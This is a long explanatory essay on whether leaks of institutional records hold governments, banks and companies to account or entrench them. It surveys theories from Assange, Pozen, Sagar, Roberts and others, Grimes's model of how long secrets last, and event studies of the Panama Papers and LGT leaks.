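# Do forced leaks constrain powerful institutions or entrench them?

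## What a forced leak is and how its effects can be judged

A forced leak is the disclosure of an institution's internal records without its permission. An employee may copy files and hand them to a newspaper, or an outsider may break into a computer system and post its contents. Governments, companies and law firms have all had records leaked in this way. Some people think exposure makes powerful institutions answer for their conduct, while others think these institutions respond by hiding more, punishing their critics and getting the law rewritten in their favour.

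Most of the evidence comes from four bodies of material. In 2010 WikiLeaks, a website for confidential documents, released US military logs from Afghanistan and Iraq and then a large set of American diplomatic cables. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents on mass surveillance by American and British intelligence services. An anonymous source gave the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung the Panama Papers, about 11.5 million documents from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca (Baack, *What big data leaks tell us about the future of journalism*, 2016). In corporate breaches, intruders break into companies' systems and take passwords, card numbers or customer records, and occasionally the company's own emails, as at Sony Pictures in 2014.

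### Insiders, intruders and files that nobody publishes

Scholars have no settled definition of a leak. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of how the US government treats leakers, Pozen (2013) draws a working definition from common usage. By his definition, a leak occurs when a government insider who expects anonymity goes outside any formal process to give the media confidential information that law, policy or convention generally forbids anyone to divulge. A forced leak may also come from an outsider or involve a company, but the term excludes disclosures that superiors approve, which Pozen's definition covers. If a minister quietly tells a deputy to brief a reporter, for example, the leak is not forced. Pozen argues that much of what Washington calls leaking happens in a gray area between full authorisation and none.

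An insider who leaks material already has access to it, so the breach lies in passing it on, while an intruder has to break in first. Shires (2019), in *Hack-and-leak operations*, distinguishes intrusion (unauthorised access to networks) from influence (the use of digital technology to shift public debate). A hack-and-leak combines the two by following an intrusion with deliberate publication, usually to damage the target. Coleman, in *The Public Interest Hack*, lists nineteen cases between 2008 and 2017 and argues that the tactic became a recognisable political method only in 2011, after the hacker collective Anonymous published the emails of HBGary Federal, a US security contractor. Readers have an extra reason to doubt such material, because attackers may release it unchanged or manipulate it first, as the Bavarian State Ministry of the Interior warns in *'Hack and Leak' & 'Hack and Publish'*.

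An intruder may also keep everything, in which case there is an intrusion but no leak. Coleman writes that hackers have long entered systems for fun, learning or showmanship and taken documents they never released. Spies do much the same for their governments, and Pozen distinguishes espionage from leaking. Such a theft can badly harm the institution and give a rival or a blackmailer real power over it, but the public learns nothing, and no court or parliament has anything new to act on.

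Disclosure required by law is different from a forced leak, even when the institution resents it. Freedom-of-information laws and corporate governance codes create formal duties to disclose, which officials must balance against security, privacy and commercial confidentiality. Davis and Meckel (2012) point out in *Political Power and the Requirements of Accountability in the Age of WikiLeaks* that mass leaking involves no such procedure. The disclosed material can still look identical. In the early 2000s, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published more than 600,000 Enron emails online to help the public understand whether the energy company had helped create an energy shortage in California. According to Coleman, journalists paid the emails little attention.

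### From exposure to constraint

Accountability means that an institution must answer to a body that can punish it or change its rules. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), the standard academic account, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. Transparency alone is not accountability, because it does not require any particular forum to examine what is disclosed. A leak supplies facts without the actor's explanation, and it does not create a forum where none existed.

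Several things therefore have to happen before exposure turns into constraint.

1. Someone publishes the records, or reporting based on them.
2. The public pays attention to the contents.
3. A body with the power to punish takes up the matter: a court, a regulator, a parliament, sometimes a board of directors.
4. That body imposes a sanction, such as a fine, a dismissal or a prison sentence.
5. A legislature or regulator changes the rule that allowed the conduct.
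6. The new rule survives, and someone still enforces it once the story is old.

The order can vary. A parliament can change a rule without anyone losing a job. Different bodies may also do different parts of the work, as in Bovens's example of an ombudsman who can expose waste but must leave it to parliament to press the minister.

The contents of even a very large leak can easily go unnoticed. Davis and Meckel argue that a flood of documents can hide the important ones, and that journalists had to sift the diplomatic cables before most people could make sense of them. Citizens will sensibly stay ignorant if reading the files would take many hours and bring them little personal benefit. Those who do read them and object still have no way to know how many others object, or to act together. Davis and Meckel conclude that WikiLeaks-style transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for political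 accountability.

Colvin, in *The Logic of Leaks, reconsidered*, is far more hopeful. She works for the Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers, and she argues that a searchable public archive keeps a leak politically relevant long after news coverage ends, because specialists and amateurs keep finding things in it and correcting the press. Both views may be right, since an archive helps people who are already looking, while Davis and Meckel are worried about everyone else. Davis and Meckel were also writing within two years of the cables' release, which is early to judge whether laws would change.

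Attention can also shift from what a leak reveals to the hack behind it. *The Simulation of Scandal* (2020) examines four hack-and-leak operations in US politics between 2016 and 2019, which public accounts attribute to the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. It treats them as deliberate attempts to direct moral judgement against a target, and finds that they can backfire because the hack itself becomes the scandal once people discover it.

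One rough set of figures covers the later steps. The Reuters Institute's *Gauging the Global Impacts of the ‘Panama Papers’ Three Years Later* (2019) used a baseline of 88 countries and found some form of official deliberation in 45% of them, consequences for particular people or firms in a third, and at least one concrete reform in 18%. A country can appear in one category without the others, so these are not successive stages. The count does not separate far-reaching reforms from cosmetic ones, so it does not test the last step.

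The sequence can stop partway. Suppose an engineer at a water company leaks emails in which managers agree to alter the lead readings for three towns. Newspapers cover the story for two weeks, and nearly every resident hears of it. But the water inspectorate can only issue advice, and the one prosecutor who could bring a case reports to a minister whose department owns a third of the company. Nobody opens an inquiry, and the managers keep their jobs.

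### How institutions respond

Retrenchment is an institution's defensive response to exposure, such as tighter secrecy, punishment of sources or a law that permits what came out. The water company would be retrenching if it started deleting all emails after thirty days and sued the engineer. Legalisation is retrenchment through law, in which parliament authorises a practice that a leak had shown to be unlawful or of doubtful legality, for instance by raising the permitted level of lead. Displacement means that the exposed conduct moves to another place, firm or method instead of stopping, as it would if the company handed its testing to a more lenient laboratory. Entrenchment is a stronger claim than any of these. It means that the institution's power ends up more secure than it would have been without the leak.

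The United States provides clear examples of retrenchment after 2010. *Whistleblowers and leak activists face powerful elites in struggle to control information* (Hintz, 2016) describes the Insider Threat Program, which requires employees of US agencies to report "suspicious" behaviour by their colleagues. Prosecutions also rose. In 2013, Pozen counted roughly a dozen federal cases over leaks to the media since the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them brought under the Obama administration.

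A single leak can both make an institution more accountable and entrench its power. France passed an Intelligence Act in 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures. According to Tréguer (2017), in *Intelligence Reform and the Snowden Paradox*, it legalised the bulk tapping of international cables that the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, had done since 2008. The act also gave people a new way to complain to the country's highest administrative court, though the procedure is secret and does not cover international surveillance. People disagree about how to judge such a law. It gave the agency legal protection for a dubious practice, but it also replaced secret interpretations of old statutes with public text that opponents could challenge in court. Tréguer is mostly pessimistic, but thinks those challenges could yet use the law to restrict the surveillance it was meant to protect.

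A leak's effects can also differ by country. The Reuters Institute recorded threats, dismissals or other backlash against journalists in 17% of the Panama Papers countries, almost as many as saw reform, but they were largely different countries. Reform clustered in Europe and North America, and backlash in countries with poor records on press freedom. A single worldwide verdict on that leak would hide these opposite results.

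### What would have happened anyway

A leak caused a reform only if the reform would not have come, or not so soon, without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The French case shows the difficulty. A government white paper had promised intelligence legislation in 2008, and in mid-May 2013 the deputy Jean-Jacques Urvoas presented a 200-page report which warned that France risked condemnation by the European Court of Human Rights because its agencies were acting outside any legal framework. The first newspaper story from Snowden's files appeared about two weeks later. The Paris attacks of January 2015 then gave the government its political opening. In Tréguer's reading, the disclosures strengthened the case for legalisation by exposing the agencies to lawsuits, but also made a bill politically riskier.

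Claims that leaks entrench institutions need the same caution, because an agency that grows after a leak may already have been growing. about:intel's *Major oversight gaps in the French intelligence legal framework* reports that the main French agencies had vastly expanded their staff and resources in the years around a 2021 revision of the intelligence act. That growth had begun in 2008, five years before the Snowden leaks, when President Sarkozy approved €700 million and more than 600 new technical staff for the DGSE.

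Credit for good outcomes is no easier to assign. The Reuters Institute includes the Lebanese parliament's October 2016 vote to lift bank secrecy in its count of Panama Papers reforms, but says Lebanon wanted to avoid a blacklist that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was to introduce the following year. The leak may have helped, but the blacklist might have been enough on its own. The institute warns that nobody can attribute such events definitively or exclusively to the reporting.

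Famous leaks are also a selected sample. Intruders and sources publish when they have something damaging, and the public rarely hears about the rest. In January 2011 Anonymous hackers got into the Tunisian prime minister's email servers, hoping to help the revolt there, and Coleman reports that they found nothing worth releasing. Even damaging material can go unnoticed. When the campaigner Bev Harris obtained the internal files of the voting-machine company Diebold, she sent more than 100,000 bulletins to editors and producers, at first to no effect. The Reuters Institute calls the Panama Papers a "best-case scenario" for investigative journalism. It compares them with an earlier study by the economist James Hamilton, which covered thirty years of entries for an American investigative-reporting prize. Fewer than 2% of those entries mentioned new legislation, even though reporters had thought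 these stories worth submitting. Anyone who reasons only from the celebrated cases will probably overestimate how much reform, and how much retaliation, a typical leak causes.

Secrecy also distorts the record. Sagar (2013), replying to Pozen, observes that the secrecy of intelligence work often prevents a full accounting of the harm from unauthorised disclosures. The benefits are hard to measure for the same reason. Fear of a leak may lead one official to drop an unlawful plan and another to carry it out without writing anything down, and neither leaves a document behind. These may be the largest effects of leaks, in either direction, but they are very hard to observe.

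### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can describe how a leak might affect an institution and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. Natural experiments come closest to showing what would have happened without the leak, by comparing the firms or account holders it exposed with similar ones it did not. This comparison requires outcomes that somebody measures, such as share prices or bank deposits, so it can't show whether a ruling party has become harder to remove.

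The legal and political record can show that a minister resigned or a statute passed, and when. It usually lacks a comparison group, and what it includes depends on who kept it. The 147 outcomes in the Reuters Institute's study came mainly from the blog and Twitter feed of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which had coordinated the reporting, so they reflect what the journalists noticed and thought relevant.

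Surveys and data on behaviour, such as web searches before and after a disclosure, can show whether people noticed it, changed their minds or grew more careful, though a change of opinion punishes nobody until some forum acts on it. Researchers usually study corporate breaches with event studies, which compare a company's share price around the date of the news with the price expected without it. The gap is an estimate of what investors expect the breach to cost. If the intruders took customers' card numbers, a small fall in the price is weak evidence of what would happen if they had published proof of fraud by the directors.

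Reports on intrusions by states and AI agents describe what attackers can do and, less often, what they wanted. They cover only the break-ins that somebody detected and chose to disclose, so they omit any intruder who copied everything, published nothing and left no trace.

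## Theories of how leaks weaken or strengthen institutions

Somebody outside the institution has to act at each of the six steps from publication to a lasting rule. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, thought leaks could weaken an institution even if no outsider acted. He set out the idea in December 2006, four years before the releases that made him famous, in the essay *Conspiracy as Governance* and a short blog post. Most later theorists think he was wrong, but they disagree about why.

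### Assange's secrecy tax

In *Conspiracy as governance*, Assange argues that authoritarian rulers' plans would provoke resistance if people knew of them, so successful rulers conceal them. He considers this concealment enough to make the rulers a conspiracy. He describes the conspiracy as a network, with conspirators as nails hammered into a board at random and their lines of communication as twine looped between them. Killing every conspirator would end the conspiracy, but so would cutting every line. He also compares it to a beast whose blood thickens and slows until it collapses because it can no longer understand what is happening around it.

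If ten officials all talk to one another, 45 pairs can share what they know. If they are split into two groups of five that never speak to each other, only 20 pairs remain. The office has lost more than half of its connections without losing any officials.

In a blog post reproduced in History of Information's *Wikileaks Manifesto*, Assange argues that leaks make it harder for secretive or unjust organisations to keep power. He reasons that leaks cause "fear and paranoia" among their leaders, who then restrict internal communication in case somebody passes it on. He calls the resulting loss of efficiency a "secrecy tax". In his view, it makes the organisation think less well and adapt more slowly, which weakens its hold on power.

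This theory doesn't depend on public outrage or a court. Pozen likewise interprets Assange's main aim towards the US government as frightening officials into cutting off their own flow of information, more than revealing and deterring particular abuses. WikiLeaks also made a more conventional case on its website, which promised that better scrutiny would reduce corruption and strengthen democracy. Fenster's *Disclosure's Effects* compares this claim with the assumptions behind ordinary transparency laws. A leak that changes no law has failed by the website's standard, but it may have succeeded by the standard of Assange's essay if officials no longer dare to email each other.

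### Whether unjust organisations suffer most

Assange thinks fear of leaks can help fight injustice because it harms some organisations more than others. The more secretive or unjust an organisation is, the more its leaders have to fear. Unjust systems also make enemies, and in many places they "barely have the upper hand", so even a modest loss of efficiency could let their opponents replace them.

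The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, disputes nearly every part of Assange's theory. She points out that his idea of a conspiracy would cover families, Human Rights Watch and WikiLeaks itself, since they all keep things from people who might object. She also argues that good governments need discretion too, and that leaders who fear digital leaks can stop writing things down and keep talking.

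Carpenter supports that last point with two wars. In 1971 the West Pakistani army left documents that reflect a deliberate campaign of mass rape in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The Bosnian Serb army used the same tactics in the 1990s without leaving such records, and the court in The Hague had to infer intent from eyewitness accounts and from what the perpetrators did and said. Carpenter expects mass leaks to disable the parts of government most willing to document their work, while the worst conspiracies move offline. She concedes that abuse without a bureaucracy is probably less efficient, a version of Assange's tax, but adds that the killers in Rwanda, with little technology, murdered more people per day than the SS.

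The threat of leaks can also harm institutions that have done nothing wrong. Social workers at a child protection office have to write down which relative they suspect of hurting a child, because a court will want to see their reasons and a colleague may take over the case. If they expect hackers to post the notes online, they will write less, and some children will be in more danger. The same threat hampers a smuggling ring of eight people less, because the ring needs no notes.

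How much a leak harms an organisation therefore seems to depend on how much the organisation relies on written records and how many people must share them. Large lawful bureaucracies and large police states both rely heavily on widely shared records. But a dictatorship can frighten potential leakers in ways a democracy can't, and it can stop its newspapers from printing leaked material. Assange's premise might still hold for a weak and hated regime with a big bureaucracy, but he gives no reason to think most unjust organisations are like that.

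Nobody has measured the tax directly, but *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) provides an indirect check. The researchers studied nearly a million State Department cables from 1973 to 1978, a period that followed or included Watergate, the exposure of the secret bombing of Cambodia and the Senate's Church Committee hearings on covert CIA operations. They found no clear trend in the proportion of cables that officials classified, though exposure on that scale ought to have changed how officials communicated. There was no clear trend even after Jimmy Carter became president and promised an open foreign policy.

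This is weak evidence against Assange, because a steady share of secret cables does not show whether diplomats stopped writing some things down. The archive also lacks the text of 128,026 cables that archivists had meant to keep. The State Department lost some data when it moved between computer systems, and somebody deliberately deleted some telegrams.

### Leaks that officials find useful

Assange assumed that leaders want to stop leaks, but Pozen found that American officials had seldom tried very hard to do so. His information requests to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Energy, State and the Treasury turned up no records of administrative penalties for people suspected of leaking to the media, even though such penalties are easier to impose than criminal ones and attract less publicity. In 2000 President Clinton vetoed a bill, backed by the CIA, that would have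 made it a crime to knowingly disclose any classified information. Pozen concludes that senior officials tolerate leaks partly because they benefit from them.

One benefit is cover for the White House's own disclosures, which Pozen calls "plants". His example is press reports on CIA drone strikes in Yemen. He assumes that the president or his delegates authorised the anonymous briefings behind these stories. The public learned roughly what the CIA was doing and that Yemen's government had consented. But since nobody had officially acknowledged the programme, it remained classified, and the US government could still refuse requests for records about it.

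Planted leaks work only if readers can't be sure they were planted. If prosecutors punished every unauthorised source, any source who escaped punishment would look like a mouthpiece for the president, and reporters who relied on such sources would look like propagandists. Some genuine leaks therefore have to go unpunished. Pozen thinks leakiness also placates journalists, members of Congress and campaigners who might otherwise push harder against secrecy.

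On this account, a modest number of forced leaks can entrench an executive. The government puts up with some embarrassment and keeps a system with much secrecy and little legal accountability. Pozen writes that officials' planted disclosures need leaks as plants need water, but "are unlikely to thrive in a downpour". After the mass disclosures by Snowden and Chelsea Manning, the soldier who supplied WikiLeaks with its 2010 files, he thought senior officials might have to give up some of their own freedom to leak.

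Even so, Pozen expected the burst of prosecutions under President Obama to fade, because keeping it up would be too damaging for presidents. The forecast did poorly in its first few years. In 2017, the Trump administration also signalled that it would pursue leaks aggressively, according to the American Constitution Society (ACS 2017). Pozen had warned that new technology for catching leakers might disrupt the old pattern, so the continued crackdown weakens his forecast more than his account of earlier decades.

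### Who judges the leaker

Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, agrees that planted stories help presidents but doubts that officials tolerate harmful leaks to disguise the planted ones. Experienced observers can often guess the source of a story by asking whom it helps. Senator John McCain and several commentators did this with stories about the drone programme and pointed to the White House. The need for cover also does not explain why the government let newspapers publish the NSA's sources and methods, which a federal statute prohibits.

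Sagar thinks the government mostly tolerates such leaks because it has little choice. If prosecutors routinely subpoenaed American journalists, sources would take their documents to publishers abroad. Lie detectors are unreliable. A president who cracks down also faces months of hostile coverage and pressure from civil liberties groups, in a country that already distrusts state secrecy. Pozen takes the rarity of punishment as evidence of the executive's skill, while Sagar takes it as evidence that law and public opinion limit what the executive can do. Both explanations fit a low number of prosecutions, but their predictions differ if leakers become easier to catch. On Sagar's account, prosecutions should rise unless politics prevents it, whereas on Pozen's, presidents will hold back out of self-interest.

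Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) raises a problem that remains whichever of them is right. Congress and the courts depend on the executive to tell them what it is hiding, so an unauthorised disclosure may be the only effective check on abuse. But leakers also escape control. They decide alone, often without knowing the whole story, and may be acting on a grudge or to help a political party. Citizens can't easily tell whether a leaker's decision was sound, because the records they would need are secret too.

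Editors are a doubtful safeguard against reckless disclosures. In 2012 the Associated Press published details of an al-Qaeda bomb plot, and the Justice Department later obtained its phone records. Sagar notes that the newspaper industry's association condemned the seizure but did not criticise the disclosure, which he thinks exposed no wrongdoing. He finds it hard to name a news organisation that has suffered serious consequences for a reckless story.

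His book proposes conditions for a justified leak. The leaker should have clear evidence of wrongdoing, disclose no more than is necessary, and come forward by name so that others can judge the motive. An anonymous intruder who posts a company's entire mail server meets few of these conditions. Such an intruder may weaken an unaccountable institution but still leave power with someone who is also unaccountable.

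### Open secrets and hypocrisy

In *The WikiLeaks Illusion*, Roberts (2011), a scholar of government secrecy, argues that WikiLeaks overestimated what exposure can do. He says WikiLeaks believed that the social order is deceptive and brittle, and would collapse once people saw how power really works. He first compares the quarter of a million leaked cables with the 2.4 million that, according to a State Department official, the department sent through other systems over most of the same period. Officials had classified only 6% of the leaked cables as secret.

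Publication did not guarantee an audience. In 2008 WikiLeaks released American military manuals on counterinsurgency, and its spokesman at the time, Daniel Domscheit-Berg, expected intense interest from journalists. He later wrote that "no one cared" because the subject was too complex. WikiLeaks also relied on companies with no stake in its cause. Amazon stopped hosting its material three days after the cables appeared, and PayPal stopped processing donations two days later. Roberts thinks these firms hardly needed political pressure to drop WikiLeaks, since it brought them little revenue and a lot of trouble.

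Roberts's strongest argument is that a leak's effect depends on its political context. The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that leaked in 1971, helped change policy because the public was already exhausted by the war and increasingly distrustful of authority. No comparable movement existed in 2010, when the US diplomatic cables leaked. Most Americans also already suspected much of what the cables contained and were prepared to tolerate it.

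Two other political scientists, Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore, drew almost the opposite conclusion from open secrets. In *The End of Hypocrisy* (2013), they argued that the United States benefits from an international order whose rules it promotes and sometimes breaks, and that its allies had found it convenient to ignore the violations. The documents from Manning and Snowden often confirmed what foreign governments already believed. But a prime minister who privately assumes that the Americans are spying can't stay silent once voters have read the proof. Davis and Meckel, drawing on the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, similarly argue that the cables mattered because they turned unpleasant facts into common knowledge. For Farrell and Finnemore, Washington must now choose between following its stated principles more closely and promoting them less.

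Farrell and Finnemore differ from Roberts partly because they are writing about foreign leaders, who had to be seen to respond, while he is writing about American voters, who could ignore the leaks. Exposing hypocrisy can certainly make a double standard harder to maintain, but it works only on institutions that claim to have standards. A government that openly asserts a right to spy on everyone has no hypocrisy to expose. Assange expected leaks to hurt unjust systems most, but if Farrell and Finnemore are right, leaks may do the most harm to the systems with the highest public ideals. An institution can also avoid this harm by giving up its ideals without changing its conduct.

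Fenster doubts that anyone can forecast the effects of leaks. American secrecy law assumes that judges and officials can weigh a disclosure's benefits against its harms. He looked for the consequences of the WikiLeaks releases in military operations, diplomacy, public opinion and information-sharing inside government, and concluded that nobody could reliably estimate them beforehand or even afterwards. In her reply, *Balancing and the Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information*, Papandrea summarises his position as the "impossibility" of balancing.

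This is persuasive as a warning to judges, but less so as a claim about leaks in general. Researchers who compare many similar leaks may find regular effects that no single case would reveal, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Fenster was also describing events only up to December 2011. In *Bullets of Truth*, Fenster (2019) writes more specifically that Assange's theory has proved far too simple, and that WikiLeaks became a bit player in the geopolitical drama it had hoped to disrupt.

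### How long a secret can last

These theories deal with the effects of leaks and mostly leave aside how likely a given secret is to come out. David Robert Grimes, a physicist working in cancer research at Oxford, offered a simple model of that likelihood in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to test whether the huge plots in popular conspiracy theories could stay hidden. The model covers only leaks by insiders, deliberate or accidental, and not discovery by outsiders, as Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016) explains.

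Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same small chance p of leaking it in a given year. The chance that one person stays quiet for the year is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains, 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The probability L that the secret is out after t years is then:

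L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. If p is 0.000004 (four in a million) and there are 30,000 insiders, the chance of a leak in any year is about 11.3%. Over ten years the exponent is −1.13, which gives a 68% chance of exposure. With 300 insiders, the ten-year chance is about 1.2%.

The formula above holds when the number of insiders is constant, as the paper's results and conclusions assumed. If the number changes, because some insiders die, for example, the yearly risk changes too, but the original equation assumed a constant rate. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced it with one that adds up the changing risk over the whole period. In PLOS One's *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a reply to the reader who had spotted the mistake acknowledged that the old version tended to understate exposure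 when the group was shrinking.

A more serious weakness is that Grimes estimated p from known scandals, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*. Secrets that nobody ever exposed can't appear in such a sample, so the estimate probably makes exposure look more likely than it is. The sample also had only three cases: the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study (in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated), and a scandal over faulty FBI forensics. Grimes assumed that each secret had reached an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. For the NSA, with 30,000 insiders over about six years, this gives p of roughly 0.000004. For the FBI, with 500 insiders over the same period, p is about sixty times higher. At that rate, a secret shared by 300 people would have a 51%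 chance of coming out within ten years.

The model also assumes that insiders decide independently. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this, based on a model of staff in Britain's health service. A colleague who backs a whistleblower has to give evidence, which draws attention to the colleague's own conduct. When wrongdoing is widespread, nearly everyone has something to lose, so people who privately believe the report stay silent. More implicated insiders may then add little to the risk of exposure. Leaked documents can partly avoid this problem, because a journalist may be able to verify them without a second witness. An outside intruder avoids it entirely, and needs only one way into the system however few people share the secret.

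Grimes's formula can still make Assange's idea more precise. Suppose a site like WikiLeaks makes each insider ten times as likely to leak. The table gives the chance of exposure within ten years before and after that change.

| People who know | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.00004 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 3,000 | 11% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 68% | 99.9% |

An agency with 30,000 insiders could return to its old level of risk only by cutting the number with access to 3,000. The secrecy tax is the work that the other 27,000 can no longer do properly. A clique of 300 would have roughly an 89% chance of keeping its secret for a decade without changing anything. In this model, the burden depends on the size of an operation, not on whether it is just.

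### What each theory predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about what should follow a large leak, and each would be in trouble if certain things happened instead.

| Theory | Expected result of a large leak | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assange | The institution shares less internally and works worse; unjust ones lose power first | Officials switch to speech and carry on as before, or lawful bodies suffer more |
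| Pozen | A crackdown follows, then fades as leaders rediscover the use of leaks | Heavy prosecution continues under several governments |
| Sagar | Punishment rises as far as law, technology and politics allow | Leaders hold back even when punishment has become easy and popular |
| Roberts | Little changes unless a strong movement already wants the change | Major reforms follow where no such movement existed |
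| Farrell and Finnemore | The institution changes its conduct or drops its public claims | Allies protest, then cooperate as before, while the double standard survives |
| Fenster | No dependable pattern appears | Studies of many similar leaks keep finding the same effect |

Tighter secrecy after a leak does little to show which of these theories is right. Assange would see it as the secrecy tax starting to work, Pozen would expect it to pass, and Sagar would say the government had always wanted it. American agencies did restrict access to sensitive files after 2010, as all three could have predicted. Better evidence would be whether the agencies then did their jobs worse, and whether anyone outside them gained the power to change what they did.

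## Studies that use leaked offshore records as natural experiments

Banks and law firms in tax havens, places that offer foreigners low taxes and secrecy, keep records of their clients. When these records leak, economists can match the clients to tax files or share prices and see how their behaviour changed.

### Why a leak resembles an experiment

In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, so any later difference probably comes from the drug. A natural experiment relies instead on an outside event that affects one group and spares a similar one, at a time neither group chose. The Panama Papers were roughly such an event, because they exposed clients of Mossack Fonseca, which had an estimated 5–10% of the world market for shell companies (companies that exist mainly on paper), but not clients of its rivals.

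These studies need the leak to be a surprise, because clients who expect one can move their money first. In *The Value of Offshore Secrets*, O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume (2019) studied how the Panama Papers affected listed companies. For a 2017 draft, they searched the news for Mossack Fonseca and found only 25 articles in the fifteen months before the leak was published. Nobody had edited the firm's Wikipedia entry since the previous July. Mossack Fonseca may have warned some clients by email two days before the story broke, but that was on a Friday after the New York exchanges had closed.

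The exposed and unexposed groups still differ, because people choose whether to hide money offshore. Companies linked to the Panama Papers were larger than others and did more business in corrupt countries. Economists therefore compare how each group changed over time. If the two groups followed similar trends for years and diverged just when a leak exposed one of them, the leak is a plausible cause. The method fails if something else affected only the exposed group at the same time.

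### How to calculate an abnormal return

For an event study, researchers take about a year of prices from before the event and estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is the share's average daily return when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days to get the cumulative abnormal return.

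A hypothetical bank is worth 50 billion Swiss francs and has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. News of a leak breaks on day 1.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.4% | −0.8% |
| 2 | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.5% | −0.7% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.6% | −0.6% |
| 4 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% | +0.1% |
| Total | −0.5% | −0.6% | −2.6% | −2.0% |

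The shares fell by 2.6%, and the market accounts for 0.6 points of that. The remaining 2.0 points, or one billion francs, is the estimated effect of the leak. Share prices also move for no obvious reason, so the researcher checks how often the bank's shares had an abnormal fall this large over four ordinary days. If it happened every month or two, the estimate would be very weak evidence that the leak caused the fall.

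### Listed companies in the Panama Papers

In their draft, O'Donovan and colleagues started with 23,540 listed companies in 73 countries. They searched the leaked files for the names of these companies' subsidiaries and directors, and of the subsidiaries' directors. They measured the linked companies' returns around three dates in 2016: the first news stories on 3 April, the announcement on 26 April that a searchable database was coming, and its release on 9 May. They compared these with the returns of companies in the same country and industry that had no link to the leak.

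In the final version, O'Donovan and colleagues estimate that the leak cut the value of 338 exposed companies by 0.9% relative to other firms, a total of $174 billion, or about $500 million each. In the draft, the fall came from offshore links that investors could not have found before the leak. Companies whose offshore subsidiaries were already visible in public data had no measurable loss.

After the leak, exposed companies' sales in countries with a reputation for corruption fell by 5–6% relative to unexposed companies', and the exposed companies avoided less tax. Among exposed companies, those with weak corporate governance lost less value. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that their managers had been using offshore companies to steal from shareholders, and that the leak made this harder. If so, exposure constrained those managers even where no court had acted.

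The main difficulty is telling whether investors sold because they thought a company would have to stop paying bribes or because they thought it would be fined for old ones. In the draft, there was no significant difference in the fall in share prices between companies still using their offshore vehicles and those that had closed them, on average seven and a half years earlier. This suggests that expected fines for past conduct explain part of the fall. The later drop in sales is better evidence that conduct changed, although a rival could have won the same contracts with its own bribes.

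The matching is also imperfect. In the draft, most of the links ran through a person rather than a subsidiary, so a company could count as exposed because one of its directors had a private shell company. Errors like this usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Between the draft and the final version, the number of exposed companies fell from 397 to 338, while the estimated loss rose from $135 billion to $174 billion. The sign of the effect looks solid, but the total depends heavily on which companies count as exposed.

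### The LGT leak and those that followed

An earlier leak gives better evidence on whether leaks deter people they do not name. Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician, copied customer files from LGT, a bank in Liechtenstein, and sold data on its German customers to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. The leak became public on 14 February 2008, when police raided the home of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post. These records went straight to authorities that could punish tax evaders, without first having to draw public attention.

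In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2017) asked whether the leak also scared customers of other banks. They compared foreign-owned deposits in 15 havens with those in 23 other banking centres. Deposits held by households and companies had grown at a similar pace in both groups for two years. In the first quarter of 2008, they kept growing outside the havens but almost stopped growing inside them, opening a gap of more than ten percentage points. Johannesen and Stolper call this a flight of deposits, though the average haven mostly failed to gain new money.

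Deposits that banks held with each other showed no such gap, which makes a general shock to haven banks less likely. The United States' legal campaign against Swiss banks is also a less likely cause, since it did not begin until August. But the data are quarterly totals for whole countries during a financial crisis, and they cannot be used to trace where the missing money went.

Johannesen and Stolper used daily share prices to study 38 listed banks or parent companies, not including LGT, whose Swiss operations American authorities later investigated or which later admitted helping Americans evade tax. Over four trading days, their cumulative abnormal return was about −2%, or −3% when weighted by bank size. The eight later investigated lost 6.1%, while those that came forward voluntarily lost 1.2%. Swiss banks with no known ties to evasion gained 0.1%.

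In this case, the leak did most harm to the institutions most involved in wrongdoing, as Assange expected. The harm probably came from customers and investors reacting to a higher risk of being caught. He thought leaks would work by making insiders stop talking to each other, but the data contain no evidence that this happened at the banks.

Johannesen and Stolper also checked whether the two results fit together. The banks were worth almost 1,000 billion francs, so a 3% fall comes to about 30 billion. If foreigners withdrew 10% of their wealth in Switzerland, or 300 billion francs, and the banks had earned 0.5% a year on it, the banks would lose 1.5 billion francs of profit a year. An investor who discounts future income at 5% a year would value a permanent loss of that size at 1.5 ÷ 0.05 = 30 billion francs.

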